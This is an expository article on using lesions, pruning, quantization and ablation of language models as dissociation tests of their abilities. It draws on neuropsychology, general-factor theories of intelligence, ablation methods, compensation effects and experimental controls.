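# Lesion, pruning and quantization studies as dissociation tests of language model abilities

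## Damage as evidence about how abilities are organised

In lesion studies of language models, researchers deliberately damage a trained model and measure which of its abilities suffer. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of a text, and a large one can also translate, do arithmetic, write programs and answer questions about geography. Most developers do not build separate parts for these abilities but train the whole model in one process that adjusts a large collection of numbers, so it is not obvious whether the abilities depend on the same parts of the model or on different ones.

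Damaging a language model can help show whether its abilities share the same machinery. If they do, losing some of that machinery should make the model worse at all of them together. If they depend on different parts, damage in the right place should take away one ability and leave the others nearly intact.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found a result of the second sort in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. In each of six models, they identified the 0.1% of neurons (the network's smallest computing units) that mattered most for one task, disrupted them, and tested the model on 45 other tasks. Disrupting the neurons for a language task, such as making a verb agree with its subject, lowered accuracy by an average of 20.4% on other language tasks, but by less than 0.5% on formal, physical and social reasoning. The separation was much weaker in other domains.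 For example, disrupting the neurons for a social reasoning task lowered accuracy by 7.9% on other social tasks and by 2.0% in the remaining domains. How much we can infer about a model's organisation from such gaps depends on an argument that neuropsychologists developed for people with brain injuries.

### Single and double dissociation

The standard illustration comes from reading aloud. English has regular words such as MINT, whose pronunciation follows the usual spelling rules, and irregular words such as PINT, which break them. A skilled reader can also pronounce a non-word such as SLINT at first sight.

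McCarthy and Warrington described a patient, KT, whose ability to read irregular words was badly impaired. Plaut, McClelland and colleagues report in *Understanding Normal and Impaired Word Reading* (1996) that KT read 100% of non-words, 100% of common regular words and 89% of rare ones, but only 47% of common irregular words and 26% of rare ones. About 85% of the errors on irregular words were regularisations, in which a word is pronounced by the usual spelling rules, such as SEW as "sue". Funnell's patient WB had the opposite impairment. Bullinaria reports in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005) that WB read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest non-words.

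KT's scores alone form a single dissociation, in which damage harms one task much more than another. KT and WB together form a double dissociation, in which one patient's damage harms task A more than task B and the other's does the reverse. The same definitions apply to models, with two lesions in place of two patients.

The traditional explanation of KT and WB is that skilled readers have two routes from print to speech. A lexical route looks up whole words the reader has learned, and only this route can read PINT correctly. A non-lexical route assembles a pronunciation from letters and their usual sounds, and it is the only one that can read SLINT. Either route can read MINT. A reader with a damaged lexical route should therefore read MINT and SLINT correctly but rhyme PINT with MINT, which is roughly KT's pattern. Damage to the non-lexical route should leave a reader able to read MINT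 and PINT but not SLINT, which is roughly WB's.

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber explained in 1955 why two patients are needed, and *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) reconstructs his argument. Suppose that injury to the temporal lobes impairs a person's ability to tell shapes apart by sight but not by touch. The temporal lobes might serve vision in particular, or they might equally serve both senses, with the visual task more vulnerable to damage. A second patient, with an injury somewhere else and the reverse pattern, makes the second explanation much harder to defend. Similarly, if irregular words were merely harder to read than non-words, no patient should lose the ability to read non-words but still read irregular words, yet WB showed this pattern.

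Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, trace the idea to the French physician Bouillaud, who stated the principle in 1825, and credit Teuber with the first clear operational definition. Teuber required the two patients to have injuries in different places, but cognitive neuropsychologists, who are more interested in the mind than the brain, dropped that condition. Tim Shallice's 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* examines at length when the inference is safe and when it is not, such as when two tasks merely draw differently on one shared resource.

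Two patients with memory impairments show how evidence from brain damage can overturn a theory. In the 1960s the dominant theory held that new material reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. Patient HM fitted this theory, because after surgery on both temporal lobes he could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. Patient KF contradicted it. Given two digits, KF could recall only the first, yet KF learned new pairs of words at a normal rate. Davies recounts that when Shallice first heard of the case from his colleague Elizabeth Warrington, he told her it was theoretically impossible. Psychologists moved to models in which material can enter long-term memory without passing through the short-term store. Teuber had called double dissociation "what is needed for conclusive proof", which is too strong. Davies treats the step from a double dissociation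 to separate parts as an inference to the best explanation, which a better explanation could defeat.

### The parts of a transformer

The parts of a language model that can be damaged include its layers and its weights. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of similar layers. The weights are numbers that are adjusted during training and stay fixed in ordinary use. Small models have about a billion of them.

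The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer then makes two additions to each vector h:

h′ = h + attention(h)

h″ = h′ + feed-forward(h′)

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token. Each layer makes two additions to the vector, so if a researcher deletes a whole layer, the vector still passes to the next one, without those two additions. This helps explain how a model can lose a layer and still write sentences.

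Attention moves information between positions in the text. It consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a query for the current position and compares it with a key for every position up to that point. It converts the match scores into weights that sum to one and uses them to mix the values at those positions. It then multiplies the mixture by an output matrix and adds the result to the current position's vector. For instance, when the model fills the gap in "the keys to the cabinet ___ missing", a head might bring forward the information that "keys" is plural.

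The feed-forward step works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a much larger set of neurons, each of which computes one number, its activation, from a weighted sum of the inputs. Further weights determine what each active neuron adds back to the vector. Many current models use three matrices for this step. The "gate" and "up" matrices jointly set the activations, and the "down" matrix converts them into the output.

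Mixture-of-experts models replace the single feed-forward block with many parallel blocks, called experts. A small router sends each token to only a few of them. Training determines how the experts divide the work, and the division need not follow subjects that a person would recognise, such as law or chemistry.

None of these parts is labelled with its ability. Two abilities matter particularly in damage studies because they seem to place different demands on the model. Fact recall is answering from knowledge stored in the weights, without help from the prompt, as when the model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra". In-context learning is using information or examples in the prompt, without any change to the weights. For example, a prompt might show "lamp" turned into "pmal" and "chair" into "riahc", then give "door", which the model has to turn into "rood". A double dissociation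 between the two would require one damaged copy of the model that can still name capitals but can't pick up the reversal rule, and another that can pick up the rule but can no longer name capitals.

### Ways to damage a model

Researchers inflict damage in several ways, and often for reasons that have nothing to do with psychology:

- Ablation switches off chosen neurons, heads or layers, or replaces their activity with something else.
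- Pruning permanently removes weights or whole components, layers, heads and experts among them, usually to make a model smaller.
- Quantization stores weights or activations with fewer bits, which rounds them.
- Unlearning trains a model further in order to erase chosen knowledge.

Bullinaria distinguishes focal lesions, which remove neighbouring units or connections and suit comparisons with stroke, from diffuse lesions, which slightly disturb all the weights and suit comparisons with Alzheimer's disease. Removing one attention head is a focal lesion. Quantizing a whole model is a diffuse one, so if it impairs some abilities more than others, those abilities must be more sensitive to the same rounding.

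### What models make easier

Because brain injuries are accidents, the evidence from them has predictable faults. Ramminger, Peper and Wendt (2023), in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, list several criticisms: investigators gather the data after the injury, an injury usually disturbs more than one function, and patients partly recover. Bates and colleagues add that patients differ in the severity of their injuries and in their prior education and intelligence. A neuropsychologist who combines evidence from patients KT and WB must assume that their minds were organised in the same way before they fell ill.

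That assumption is true by construction for a model, because a researcher can make identical copies, damage each one differently, and know that any difference in the results comes from the damage or from chance in the test. The researcher can also test the intact model on each task, whereas a clinician often has to estimate a patient's earlier ability from healthy people. *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure* (Shallice, 1991) lists reorganisation of function after injury among the possible sources of error, but a model's weights do not change after the lesion unless someone retrains it.

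The researcher also chooses the site and size of each lesion, and so can produce a series that no hospital could supply from its patients. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) made 2,528 lesions in five models of about a billion weights each. Working layer by layer, they lesioned the matrices described above one at a time (query, key, value and output in attention; gate, up and down in the feed-forward step), setting a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of the weights to zero.

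Psychologists used these advantages on small networks long before large language models existed. Plaut and colleagues trained a network to turn the spelling of about 3,000 one-syllable words into sound, with a single pathway for every kind of word. They then added random noise to its connections to see whether it would read like KT. When the noise was strong enough to lower the network's score on common irregular words to KT's level, its other scores were as follows.

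| Percent correct | Common regular words | Rare regular words | Common irregular words | Rare irregular words | Non-words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient KT | 100 | 89 | 47 | 26 | 100 |
| Damaged network | 65 | 60 | 46 | 38 | 60 |

The damaged network read everything poorly, while KT's loss was selective. Milder noise gave a fair match to MP, a less impaired patient. Plaut and colleagues then explored another account of KT's type of reading, in which the pathway from spelling to sound is undamaged but had always relied on word meanings for difficult words, and fails on those words without that support. On this account, two people who read equally well before an injury could differ afterwards because they had relied on word meanings to different degrees. Two models can differ in this way only if they were trained separately.

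### Where the comparison with patients is uncertain

A thousand damaged copies of one model amount to a thorough study of a single subject. A claim about language models in general needs the same pattern in models that different teams trained on different data. Roll and colleagues found similar profiles of symptoms across three model families, but the same lesion did very different amounts of harm in different models. Further training to follow instructions cut the number of symptoms by 81%, and in a model with seven billion weights, the loss of a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. The share of weights removed is therefore a poor guide to severity, so researchers have to measure severity from the damaged model's performance.

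A lesion can also put a network into a state that never arose in training. The network's outputs may then reflect the disturbance as much as the missing part's former function, to a degree that depends on the ablation method. Roll and colleagues therefore treat their results as a stress test of the model and do not infer each component's normal function from them.

Damaged models also fail differently from patients. Roll and colleagues scored the models' outputs for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, and compared them with 5,000 responses from people with aphasia scored on the same scale. Every symptom they looked for appeared in the models, but in proportions largely unlike the patients'. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) reports a closer match. It applies a statistical tool that predicts the site of a stroke from a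 patient's errors to the errors of language models. For models with mostly meaning-related errors, the tool predicted lesions in the brain region that the theory of human language would suggest. However, the tool had learned from patients, and the paper notes that the anatomical pattern may come from them and reveal nothing about how the models are organised.

*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) takes the comparison further by proposing that a component a model lacks by design can serve as a controlled lesion, with the advantage that the removal is "exact, verifiable, and reproducible". The absence is exact, but a model that never had the component learned to work without it, so it is not equivalent to a model that lost the component after training.

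In *Functional Specialisation* (1988), a chapter of his book, Shallice compares the neuropsychologist to an archaeologist. He notes that people carry their most valuable tools with them, so the remains of a settlement can give a badly skewed picture of life there. A researcher who damages a language model still has the intact original and can run it on the same tasks and record the activity of every neuron, but has to infer what each neuron contributes to an ability.

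## What one general ability predicts when a model is damaged

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, which covered science, mathematics, programming and following instructions, among other things. They used factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of unobserved dimensions behind the correlations among many scores. They needed only one dimension, a general factor that accounted for 75% of the variance in the models' scores.

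A benchmark's loading is its correlation with the factor. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, had the lowest loading, 0.768, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had the highest, 0.943. The square of a loading is the share of variance that the benchmark shares with the factor. This is 59% for Humanity's Last Exam, 89% for GPQA Diamond, and 75% on average across the ten benchmarks. The product of two benchmarks' loadings is the correlation between them that the factor implies, about 0.72 for these two.

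Earlier analyses disagreed about the number of factors. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac then analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a single dominant factor that explained about 66% of the variance. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports their result and adds an analysis of 19 models on five benchmarks, in which one dimension explained 90% of the variance. In human intelligence tests, the general factor usually explains 40–60%.

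These percentages depend on the choice of tests. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave models picture puzzles that require finding an abstract pattern, and scores on these puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the average score on standard benchmarks.

### Why the correlation does not reveal what is inside a model

Suppose a developer builds a series of models with two separate parts, one for arithmetic and one for history, and enlarges both parts in each new model. Scores on the two subjects will rise together across the series, and factor analysis will find a strong general factor. Yet if someone destroys the arithmetic part of any model, its history score will not change. The general factor here is model size, which is not a component that a lesion could remove.

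Factor analysis can also miss something that all abilities share. Every task needs the final step that turns a vector into probabilities for the next token. If that step works equally well in all models, it doesn't affect the correlations between task scores, but a model that lost it would fail at every task.

Psychologists face the same problem when they study people. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) call it a mistake to infer a general intelligence module in the brain from a general factor in test scores. Why some people do a task better than others is a different question from how people do it. For example, the amount of training may explain who is good at chess without telling us much about how people play it.

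Psychologists call the general factor g. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, which only summarises the correlations between test scores, from psychological g, a capacity that causes them. Language models give extra reasons not to infer the second from the first. Newer models beat older ones at almost everything, so an analysis that mixes several years of releases will find inflated correlations. Scores can also correlate because developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text and optimise for well-known benchmarks.

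Release date is probably not the whole explanation. Krakauer found that one dimension still accounted for 92% of the variance on four benchmarks among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. But models from a single year can differ greatly in size. The figure was 64% for the four models released from September 2024 on, which are too few to establish a decline.

### Four explanations of the general factor

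At least four arrangements could produce correlated scores, and a focal lesion should affect each differently. The simplest is a single mechanism that every task uses and that works better in some models than in others. Charles Spearman, who discovered the general factor in people in 1904, thought of it as a kind of mental energy. If a model has such a mechanism, damaging it should lower every score, while damage elsewhere should have little effect unless some tasks also use parts of their own.

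A second possibility is that the abilities rely on separate mechanisms, and an outside cause, such as the scale of training, improves them all together, as in the example of arithmetic and history. That cause acted before the lesion, so the abilities share no mechanism that a lesion could damage. A focal lesion should therefore lower one ability, and no small lesion should lower them all.

Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that the mind has many small components and that each task draws on a sample of them. This sampling theory explains correlations between tasks without a single mechanism or an outside cause. Suppose that tasks A and B use 100 components each and share 60. If the components vary independently and to the same degree from one model to another, the correlation between the two tasks will be 60/100, or 0.6. A lesion that removes a random tenth of all components will remove about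 ten of the components each task uses. A lesion that removes ten of the 40 components that only A uses will harm A and spare B, but a focal lesion is likely to do this only if those 40 lie close together. The theory therefore makes no firm prediction about focal damage without an added assumption about where the components are.

Van der Maas and colleagues report that Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected to sampling theory because it can explain a general impairment after brain damage, but not the very specific impairments that patients sometimes have. Van der Maas and colleagues reply that it is somewhat uncertain whether the evidence behind such criticisms is robust.

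They themselves favour a model called mutualism, in which abilities support one another as they grow. Learning words helps a child to reason, for instance, and reasoning helps the child to learn words. If x_i is the level of ability i, the model is

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ_{j≠i} M_ij x_i x_j / K_i

The first term describes growth at a rate a_i that levels off at a limit K_i. The second adds the help that ability i gets from each other ability j, with a strength M_ij. Growth stops when

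x_i = K_i + Σ_{j≠i} M_ij x_j

If two abilities each have a limit of 1 and help each other with a strength of 0.5, both settle at 2. If an injury then cuts the first ability's limit to 0.5 and the process continues, the first ability falls to 1.33 and the second to 1.67, even though the injury didn't damage the second directly.

Mutualism also produces a general factor from independent causes. If the two limits vary independently and equally from person to person, the abilities in this example correlate at 0.8. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that when all the abilities help one another equally, the model implies exactly the same covariances (the raw form of correlations) as a single factor with equal loadings. In that case, researchers cannot use correlations between intact individuals to tell the two theories apart, however many individuals they test.

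Mutualism, the view that abilities support one another, makes different predictions for a language model depending on when that support occurs. If language ability only helped the model learn to reason during training, lesioning it afterward should leave reasoning intact, because the weights are no longer being trained. If the model uses its language ability whenever it reasons, the lesion should make reasoning worse immediately.

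### A model with general and specific parts

Most theories of general intelligence allow for specific abilities as well. The simplest version is

t_j = λ_j g + s_j

Here t_j is the score on task j, g is the level of the general ability, λ_j is the loading, which sets how strongly the task depends on g, and s_j is everything specific to that task. Suppose that three tasks have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Different lesions would then lower their scores by these amounts:

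| Damage | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of g | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Two units of g | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| One unit of s₁ | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half a unit of g and one unit of s₃ | 0.45 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

If a lesion damages only g, the loss on task 1 is one and a half times the loss on task 3, so a moderate gap between two losses is not evidence that the lesion damaged anything more specific. The ratio stays the same however severe the damage is. Under this formula, damage to g alone can never harm task 3 more than task 1, so two such lesions can never form a double dissociation.

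Two lesions that both damage a general ability, g, can produce a double dissociation between two tasks that depend on it if one of the lesions also damages a specific part. The lesion that removes one unit of g harms task 1 more than task 3, and the lesion that removes half a unit of g and one unit of s₃ harms task 3 more than task 1.

The loadings from the 156 models describe differences between intact models, which may have nothing to do with how one model's tasks depend on its parts. It would therefore be a mistake to use them here, for example to predict that a lesion to a general mechanism would harm GPQA Diamond more than Humanity's Last Exam. A researcher has to damage the model to estimate the loadings that matter for damage. The formula also assumes that scores can fall without limit, but accuracy on a real test usually stops falling near the level of guessing.

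### Protzko and Colom's argument from brain lesions

Protzko and Colom (2021), in *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, use lesions to choose among theories of human intelligence. Their argument has four premises:

1. Very different theories can account for the positive correlations among people's test scores, and statistical fit is not enough to choose between them.
2. Each theory is also a claim about causes, so it implies what should happen to other abilities when something damages one of them.
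3. Focal lesions of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, cause local deficits and not deficits across all abilities.
4. A theory is therefore acceptable only if it allows one ability to fall while the abilities that correlate with it stay the same.

Protzko and Colom reject mutualism because it predicts that losing an ability weakens the others it supports. They also reject other network models, models that posit only correlated abilities, theories in which tests draw on overlapping mental processes, and "investment" theories, in which people use a general reasoning ability to acquire knowledge.

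Bifactor models and bond models are the theories most consistent with lesion evidence. In bifactor models, each test depends on g and on a factor for its own domain, such as language or memory, and these factors are independent. Damage to the language factor can therefore lower language scores without lowering others. Bond models, a form of Thomson's sampling theory, can allow local deficits if a lesion hits elements that few other abilities use. Protzko and Colom are more cautious about bond models, and write that lesion evidence is "possibly" consistent with one form of them.

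The third premise is too strong if it means that focal lesions never cause broad deficits. *Neuropsychological evidence of multi-domain network hubs in the human thalamus* identifies a site in the left thalamus where damage was associated with impairments in several cognitive domains. The thalamus lies beneath the cortex, so this does not directly contradict Protzko and Colom. However, in *Cognition disconnected*, a study of 473 patients, Sozer, Griffis and colleagues (2026) linked damage in some regions of the left cortex to lower g. A bifactor model fitted the patients' scores better than a correlated-factors model did.

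If some lesions cause local deficits, that is enough to reject a theory that rules them out. Broad deficits from other lesions are also consistent with a bifactor model, which predicts them wherever a lesion damages g.

The case against mutualism seems weaker to the extent that mutualism is a theory of how abilities develop. An adult's abilities may have helped one another develop in childhood but no longer need one another to work. A local deficit would then be compatible with the theory, at least soon after the injury.

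### What would count against a general factor in a language model

Protzko and Colom's reasoning also applies to language models, so a local deficit alone does not refute a general factor. Han and colleagues disrupted neurons that mattered for language and found reasoning nearly intact, as a bifactor model predicts for damage to a language factor. Their result does count against the extreme view that a model has one general ability and nothing else.

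No single lesion can refute the formula with a general part, g, and specific parts, because a defender can attribute some of any loss to g and the rest to the specific terms. The theory becomes testable only when researchers make many lesions throughout the model and examine how the losses correlate.

The clearest evidence against a general mechanism would be a thorough search that fails to find one. Researchers would damage each region of a model in turn and find that no small lesion lowers all the scores, and that a large loss on one task does not predict the size of the loss on another. The lesions would need to be similar in size, because differences in size can make losses correlate strongly even when the tasks share no mechanism. In the earlier example of a model with separate parts for arithmetic and history, removing a random tenth of the weights, then a third, then half would lower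 both scores further each time.

A small lesion that lowers every score would be evidence for one general ability if the losses stayed in roughly the same ratio to one another as the lesion grew. Separate mechanisms would not produce this pattern. The sampling theory would not predict it either, unless the small region contained components that all the tasks use.

Even then, the lesion might have destroyed something more mundane than a general ability, such as the ability to put answers in the required form. A model that can't do that will fail every test, whatever it still knows. Researchers can check for this by giving the damaged model very easy questions in the same format. If it still answers those correctly but does worse than before on harder questions in every subject, a formatting problem is unlikely to be the cause.

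## What counts as a lesion to a language model

The loss a lesion causes depends on both how the model works and how the researcher made the lesion. Researchers need to settle several choices before they can treat a pattern of losses as evidence about the model.

Lesions to a language model can be focal, like the removal of a single attention head, or diffuse, like quantization. They can also be random, or they can target the components that score highest for importance to one task, as the lesions of Han and colleagues do.

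Most ablations, unlike pruning, are temporary. The researcher overwrites a component's output while the model processes a prompt but leaves the weights unchanged, so the next prompt can run on the intact model.

Researchers may retrain the damaged model, as developers often do after pruning to recover lost accuracy. If performance on a task recovers, the remaining weights were able to learn the task, but the intact model may still have relied on the missing weights. To learn how the intact model worked, researchers therefore have to test the damaged model before retraining it.

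### Three ways to switch off a component

A researcher who switches off a component must replace its output with something. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes the usual replacements. Zero ablation inserts zeros, mean ablation inserts the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation inserts its output for another prompt chosen at random.

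Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 3 when it is singular, and later layers use the difference to choose between "are" and "is".

| | Plural subject | Singular subject |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5 | 3 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | 4 | 4 |
| Resample ablation | 5 or 3 | 5 or 3 |

Mean ablation removes the information about grammatical number and keeps the activation within its usual range. Resample ablation inserts only values that later layers normally receive, but it sometimes gives a plural sentence the value for a singular one, so those layers receive false information rather than none. Zero ablation inserts a value that never occurred in training. If later layers respond in proportion to the activation, 0 will act like an extremely singular subject, and the model will get plural sentences wrong and singular ones right with too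 much confidence.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these methods on one scale. Let a be the activation for the current prompt and a′ the activation for a matched prompt of the opposite kind. Replacing a with the value v is then a dose of

λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

A dose of 1 changes nothing, a dose of 0 removes the information, and a dose of −1 replaces the signal with its opposite. In the example, mean ablation is a dose of 0 for both kinds of sentence, but zero ablation is a dose of −4 for plural subjects and +4 for singular ones.

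The disturbance can spread because every later layer reads the same vector. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) notes that zeroing a component irrelevant to a task can push later components that matter into unfamiliar states.

Li and Janson distinguish deletion, the loss of information that the component carried, from spoofing, the harm that the replacement does by giving later layers false information. To reduce spoofing, their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least harm. They tested it on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads, on a task common in ablation studies. A sentence mentions Mary and John, then says that John gave a drink to someone, and the model has to supply "Mary". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero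 ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. All four methods remove the same information about the prompt, so most of the damage from the other three came from spoofing.

Mean ablation also depends on which prompts supply the average. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete information that varies across the chosen prompts and preserve information that is constant. If every prompt asks for a capital city, the head's average output still carries any signal that the question is about capitals. Two researchers who mean-ablate the same head using different prompts can therefore make different lesions.

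Researchers can replace a model's activity on one prompt with its activity on another, but there is no established equivalent for weights, as Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) note in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* Researchers who lesion weights, such as Roll and colleagues, commonly set them to zero, which also risks overstating the damage.

### How the rest of the model compensates

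Lesions can also understate a component's importance. Each component adds something to the final vector, so a researcher can calculate how much it directly raises the predicted token's logit, the score the token has before the model converts scores into probabilities. Removing the component would lower the logit by that amount if nothing else changed, but the logit often falls by much less.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated the layers of a seven-billion-parameter model one at a time while it completed 1,209 factual statements. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more, which they named the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, these two responses together offset about 70% of the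 drop in that logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models from several families also compensate for the loss of a single head on ordinary text. The compensation was partial on average and varied greatly from one token to the next. Perhaps 30% of it came from a step that rescales the final vector to a standard size. If losing a head shortens the vector, rescaling enlarges what remains. Zeroing a head could also raise the logit of the correct token on prompts where that head had supported it, so zero ablation does not always exaggerate damage.

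In GPT-2 small, three heads help write the correct name in the task about Mary and John. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three, the correct name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 logits to 2.29. The combined contribution of eight other heads had risen from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held those eight at their original output, the lead fell by a further 0.57.

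It is natural to picture the eight heads as spares that switch on in an emergency. Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that components which seem to compensate were already pushing against the removed signal in the intact model, and that the lesion merely takes away what they were opposing. They tested this on four models that judged statements true or false, by weakening the main signal in steps. A spare that switched on at some threshold would produce a bend in the graph of its contribution, E. What they found was close to a straight line:

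E(λ) = c + γλ

Here c is a constant, and γ is negative for a component that opposes the signal. Of the 81 components Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. That proportion is weak evidence about models in general, because they had picked components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. But in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach also followed the rule, and all seven opposed the signal.

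On either account, compensation can create a false dissociation. If a lesion removes equally important components for each of two tasks, but later layers compensate for only one of the losses, the scores will show a single dissociation.

Compensation also depends on model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared models after ablations that each removed 0.5 logits of direct support for the correct name. In a model with 410 million weights, the other components restored all of it and slightly more. In one with 12 billion, 0.38 logits of the loss remained. Roll and colleagues found that a larger model could lose a whole layer without symptoms, but the two results are compatible because Roll and colleagues did not match how much support their lesions removed. Other components also compensated for rounding. When Gupta and colleagues crudely rounded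 the weights of ten heads in the smallest model to four bits, the heads' own contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

### What single lesions miss

If one component can compensate for the loss of another, a researcher may have to lesion both to see what either does. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, lesioned a network of 19 nodes and 51 links that played the arcade game Space Invaders and averaged 337 points, against 148 for random moves. They removed each node and each link in turn, and then about 70,000 combinations, without retraining the network.

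The results of the single lesions were contradictory. Cutting the link from node 0 to itself did more harm than any other single lesion, but removing node 0 altogether, with all 11 of its links, did almost no harm.

Combined lesions showed why the player freezes when node 0 loses its link to itself. Node 0 makes the player do nothing. An input excites it, and the link to itself inhibits it. Without that link, node 0 overpowers the other actions. If the input is also cut, nothing excites node 0 and play recovers. Cutting the input alone makes no difference, so single lesions would suggest that the input has no role.

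To give each part its share of the credit, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value, a measure from game theory. Imagine removing all the parts and putting them back one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of part i is the average change in score when it returns:

γ_i = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of parts already back in place, and v is the network's score. This example uses invented round numbers for the two links and keeps the rest of the network intact.

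| Link from node 0 to itself | Input to node 0 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 100 |
| Cut | Intact | 20 |
| Intact | Cut | 100 |
| Cut | Cut | 100 |

If both are cut to begin with, restoring the self-link adds nothing when it is restored first and 80 when it is restored second, so its value is the average, 40. Restoring the input subtracts 80 when it is restored first and nothing when it is restored second, so its value is −40. Single lesions would have given the self-link a value of 80 and the input a value of 0. In the real network, too, the self-link had a high positive value and the input a large negative one.

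Similarly, in the Sprague effect in animals, a second injury, to the midbrain, partly restores vision lost after an injury to the visual cortex. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016) cite this effect in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*. They conclude that, strictly speaking, only comparing all combinations of intact and injured regions can show what each contributes. Researchers can't test every combination in a language model. Even the 51 links of the game-playing network allow more than two quadrillion combinations, so Fakhar and Hilgetag had to sample them. Researchers can still lesion chosen groups together, as Gong and colleagues did. Removing the three heads along with their eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

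### Controls

Losing enough components of any kind will harm a model, so a targeted lesion should be compared with a random one of equal size. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the components that mattered most for each of six tasks in five models. For each targeted set, they drew a random set from the remaining components with the same number of attention heads and feed-forward blocks. This matching was needed because in one model, feed-forward blocks made up about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a targeted set, so an unmatched random set would have consisted almost entirely of heads. Matching by layer is useful too, since damage to an early layer can disturb everything after it.

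On most tasks, the targeted lesions did more harm than the random ones. Li and Subramani then compared each lesion with those they had chosen for the other five tasks. A task's own lesion lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than the others did, or by 5.4 points with a different method of scoring importance. The components were therefore important for nearly every task. When Li and Subramani targeted individual neurons, the gaps grew to 29.4 and 26.8 points. A random control would not have revealed this difference between components and neurons, because it can show that the lesioned parts are important but not whether they are specific to one task.

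Lesions of equal size can differ in severity. Gong and colleagues therefore searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the three they were studying in the harm done, the change in the model's output and the depth of the heads. They then tested how well removing each set identified the eight backup heads, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Removing the studied heads scored 0.94, and removing the matched sets scored 0.40 on average. The backup heads were responding to the loss of those particular heads, not to damage in general.

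One random lesion is not enough for comparison with a targeted lesion, because it may hit an important head or miss them all. With 19 random lesions, a targeted lesion that was no different from the random ones would still be the most harmful of the 20 one time in 20.

The researcher should also use one set of prompts to choose components and another to test the lesion. Importance scores are noisy, so the top-scoring components rank high partly because of chance features in the prompts used, and testing on the same prompts would exaggerate their role. Li and Subramani chose components using 1,000 examples of each task and measured accuracy on 200 others.

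Even a well-controlled lesion shows only that a task needs a component. Hanna and colleagues point out that it does not show the component is sufficient for the task. To test sufficiency, a researcher has to keep the component and ablate the rest.

### A worked example in three languages

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, combined intact, random and targeted conditions in one design. They wanted to know whether a model handles English, Chinese and French with the same weights. They trained copies of six models further on novels in each language and scored each weight θ by

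importance = |θ| × Σ |gradient|

The gradient measures how strongly the model's prediction error depends on the weight, and the sum covers the steps of training. A weight's "core" importance was the sum of its scores for the three languages. Its importance to English in particular was its percentile rank in English minus the higher of its ranks in the other two languages.

| Condition | Weights set to zero | Purpose |
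|---|---|---|
| Intact | None | Baseline |
| Random | Randomly chosen | Harm from losing weights of any kind |
| Core | Top 1% for all three languages | Test for shared machinery |
| English, Chinese or French | Top 1% for that language in particular | Test for separate machinery |

They took the top 1% separately within each layer and each type of weight matrix, so that no lesion fell mainly on one part of the model. They did not retrain the models afterwards.

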